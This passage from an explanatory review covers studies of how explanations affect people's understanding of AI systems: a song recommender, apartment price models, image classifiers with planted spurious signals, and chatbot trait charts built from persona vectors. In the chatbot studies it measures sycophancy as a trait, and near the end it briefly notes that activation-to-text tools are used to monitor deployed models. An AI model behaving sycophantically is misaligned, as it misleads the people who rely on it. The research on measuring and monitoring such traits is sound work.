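A person taught those lessons, but most software has to present explanations on a screen. The 2013 experiment used written explanations of a song recommender. Seventeen people without a computer science background each got one of four sets on paper, which varied in how sound and how complete they were. The recommender found the 15 people most like the user among about 200,000 listeners to a music website, and took 20 artists from their listening. Its 100 decision trees then voted on which songs by those artists the user would like.

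| Version | Explanation of the song | Similar listeners shown | Chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree imitating the 100 | 10 | No |
| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Complete but unsound | A single test imitating the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |

Most people who used the medium version scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had thought it might strike the best balance. Users of the sound and complete version earned three of the four highest scores and were the only ones who correctly described how the software chose songs. The sound but incomplete version produced some of the worst scores. Each version had only four or five users, so one or two people could have caused these differences.

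People who saw the 100 trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. The researchers suspect that the complicated sheet distracted people from the rest. They point out that these people looked at the chart of the whole process 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for people who saw the single test. But half of the people who saw the trees had a version without the chart, which alone could explain the gap.

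People formed false beliefs even with a complete explanation. Everyone had a full list of the song features the software used, yet every participant at some point assumed it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One of them read the list several times and still asked whether the software used the lyrics. People talked much more about features than about how the software combined them. The chart was the most helpful for understanding how features were combined, but they rarely looked at it. Only two people mentioned how confident the software was in a song.

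The researchers later built EluciDebug around sound and complete explanations. Its users scored 52% higher on a test of understanding than people who saw no explanations, but its model had few enough parts for an explanation to list them.

### Satisfied, trusting and wrong

Asking people whether they understand or like a system is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be badly misleading. In the AuPair experiment, people who didn't get the extra lesson rated their understanding at 4.5 out of 7 on the first day and 5.25 on the last, although their test scores had not significantly improved. Their final rating was close to the 5.3 given by people who had the lesson.

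Satisfaction with AuPair's playlists was not significantly related to how well people understood the software at the end (p = 0.272). People whose understanding improved most over the five days were a little more satisfied, but the link was weak and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). In a 2013 study, people who understood the recommender better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its choices. This isn't very surprising, since people can love a playlist without knowing how it was chosen, and knowing how it was chosen doesn't make them like it.

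Trust in an explanation is a somewhat better sign. The three people who trusted their explanations least all had the complete but unsound version, and one of them wondered why loudness kept coming up. They were right to be suspicious but misidentified the flaw, rating the explanations as incomplete when these were among the most complete.

Improving a model doesn't prove understanding either, since the most successful group in EXMOS scored no better than the others on understanding.

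### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who understand a model are also better at catching its errors. They recorded their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. The model predicted the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, using either two measurements (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw its formula, which multiplied each measurement by a fixed amount and added up the results, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and both versions of the model predicted the same prices for nearly all of them.

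In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, seeing the model's formula helped people guess its predictions only when the formula was short. Those who saw a formula with two measurements guessed best, while those who saw one with eight guessed worst, behind even people who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model didn't change how people used it. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula and were told the model used eight measurements. They rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this had no effect on their estimates. Most people would have made better estimates by copying the model.

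The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the price by $700,000. People who could see the formula had enough information to spot the problem, but their own estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those of people who couldn't see it (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

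The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, and the other two experiments support this. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before learning there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

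These results seem to conflict with the 2013 music experiment, in which the fullest explanation worked best. But its participants had up to two hours with a researcher, who asked them to explain every song, while the online workers pricing apartments had no such prompting. The tests also measured different skills, describing how a model works in the music experiment and noticing an absurd answer in the apartment one. A tool for finding failures could reasonably ask users for their own answer and warn them about unusual inputs before showing how the model reached its answer.

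### Faults that nobody suspects

A spurious correlation is harder to notice than an odd input, such as a home with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it may lie in a part of the picture that nobody thinks to look at. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers were sound and others relied on a planted signal. The researchers told half the people about possible spurious signals.

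People saw either the predictions alone or one of three explanations: a heat map, the most influential training pictures, or concept scores. The concept scores showed how much a prediction depended on concepts that somebody had to define beforehand, such as stripes. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
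|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. Heat maps and concept scores did lower its rating from 4 to 3 among people who hadn't been warned, so Adebayo and colleagues are a little too pessimistic when they conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know what to look for. But 3 is the middle of the scale, which suggests that these people had become unsure about the model without finding out what was wrong with it.

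Tests without human participants show why it matters so much whether a user already suspects the flaw. In one, the researchers put a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate age groups. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when an X-ray had one, but a user who inspects only untagged X-rays won't see this. Concept scores have a similar limitation, since a user who never thinks of hospital tags won't ask for a score for them.

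Heat maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for networks that ignored it. The methods worked poorly when the planted signal was a blurred background, even if the researchers tested for it directly.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal spurious correlations that users don't know about. But it compares explanations of models with and without the fault. A user who has only the faulty model can't make that comparison, and may not notice a difference that software can measure.

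A warning can be useful without naming the exact fault. Somebody checking an image classifier could take a list of common causes of error, such as backgrounds, lighting, text and tags, and vary each one to see whether the classifier's answer changes. This misses faults that aren't on the list, but it doesn't depend on the user noticing the right highlight.

### Showing people a chatbot's traits

Chatbots have no single image to highlight, and users often care about their general manner as well as their mistakes. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 people design an emotional-support chatbot by writing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.2, a small language model with three billion weights. Participants predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out traits such as empathy and sycophancy, then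 chatted with the chatbot for ten minutes. About half also saw a circular chart of trait scores, calculated from the model's activations using persona vectors.

The researchers compared people's predictions with these scores for 15 traits, counting opposites such as "honest" and "sycophantic" separately. People misjudged 11 of them. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and much less serious. Still, people who expected more empathy tended to write prompts with higher empathy scores (a correlation of 0.68), so they had a fair idea of how prompts differed in empathy but overestimated its level.

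Some of the error may come from the scores. The researchers checked them on prompts that another language model had written to express each trait at five levels. The scores explained 73% to 90% of the variation for empathy and four other traits, about 56% for sycophancy, and only 34% for hallucination (making things up). The researchers also warn that converting people's coarse ratings to the scale of the scores may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

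People rated the chart's helpfulness at almost 6 out of 7, but it didn't change what they did. They wrote 1.64 versions of their prompt on average, compared with 1.58 for people without the chart, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar traits. People with the chart also felt no better able to predict unwanted behaviour.

Karny and colleagues report that the chart increased trust. People who saw it rated their trust at 5.60 out of 7 afterwards, compared with 5.13 for those who didn't (p = 0.042). But the first group was already slightly more trusting before seeing the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437), so the evidence that the chart raised trust is weak. If it did, this would be another case of trust rising without any measured gain in understanding.

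### Following the traits through a conversation

A 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 246 people. Everyone first chatted for ten minutes without a chart. In a second conversation, 81 people again had no chart, 85 had a chart of the traits that the system prompt alone suggested, and 80 had a chart that changed after every message and marked the message that had caused the largest swing. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot on six traits, and the researchers measured the typical gap between these ratings and the chatbot's average scores.

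The gap was smaller for people who had either kind of chart (d = −0.36), and smaller with the changing chart than with the fixed one (d = −0.32). Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread among individuals. If the errors follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.36 means that a random person with a chart has about a 60% chance of being closer to the scores than a random person without one. The benefit was mostly with a chatbot instructed to play any role, whose traits were harder to predict. As the study went on, people without a chart, unlike those with one, became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, although they had no better grounds for it.

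The score for each trait was

*s* = *a* · *v* / ||*v*||².

Here *a* stands for the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot replies, and *v* is the trait's persona vector, with length ||*v*||. Suppose the average activations are (4, 3) for empathetic answers and (1, −1) for unempathetic ones. Then *v* is the difference between them, (3, 4), and ||*v*||² is 25. The empathetic average scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96, and the unempathetic one scores (1 × 3 − 1 × 4) / 25 = −0.04. The two scores differ by exactly 1 because dividing by ||*v*||² expresses them in units of *v*'s length. The 2025 study divided by ||*v*|| instead, which would give 4.8 and −0.2.

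The formula doesn't make zero a neutral point, yet the software labelled every positive score "empathetic" and every negative score "unempathetic". In this example, activations halfway between the two averages are (2.5, 1), which score 0.46. With different averages, the halfway score could be negative. The researchers checked that scores rose steadily as prompts asked for more of a trait, with at least 90% of the variation explained, but that result would be the same wherever zero was.

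### Who was right about the chatbot?

People's ratings counted as accurate if they matched the activation scores, which were the same scores the chart displayed. The researchers reply that people couldn't copy an answer from the chart, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the chart showed one moment at a time. This is a fair point, but a person could still do well by roughly averaging the scores on the chart, without learning anything about how the chatbot behaves.

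One participant ignored the chart, saying they could judge from the replies whether the chatbot was honest or toxic. They found it very kind and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The replies did read as supportive, but the chatbot's empathy score had been negative after every message, so the study counted the rating as a large error. The activations may have reflected a coldness that didn't show in the text, or the score may have been wrong or had its zero point in the wrong place. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no independent readers rated the replies.

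Another participant had the fixed chart, which showed mild empathy, but described the chatbot as "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The chatbot's empathy score had dropped sharply after a question about retirement savings, and the participant could tell from the text alone that the chart was out of date.

The experiment shows that non-experts can read a display of activations and use it in their judgements. To test whether participants understood the chatbot's behaviour, researchers would need to ask them to predict its replies to new messages, or compare their ratings with those of people who had read the conversation without a chart. Finding the causes of that behaviour is a further step. One person watched the chart change to see which questions moved the scores most. This is a good way to find what triggers a change in tone, but it doesn't reveal what the model learned in training that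 makes a question about savings have that effect.

### Turning activations into text

A chart of six traits can only show what its designers thought to include. Newer tools translate a model's activations into written descriptions, which could in principle include something nobody had thought to list. Non-experts would find a description like "the model is attending to the sand" much easier to use than a row of numbers.

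*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's researchers are putting more effort into such tools. A full account of how a model works has proved hard to get, but translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors for deployed systems with it. The team still doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

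That matters even more for users who can't check a description against the activations. A fluent description that mentions sand may be wrong, just as a chatbot's explanation of its own mistake may be, so it needs a live test.

The experiments by Karny and colleagues tested charts, and the three tools for lay users in the survey by Huang and colleagues show estimates of chosen traits. This work therefore offers little evidence about how non-experts would handle free-form descriptions, or how often a convincing but wrong description would mislead them.
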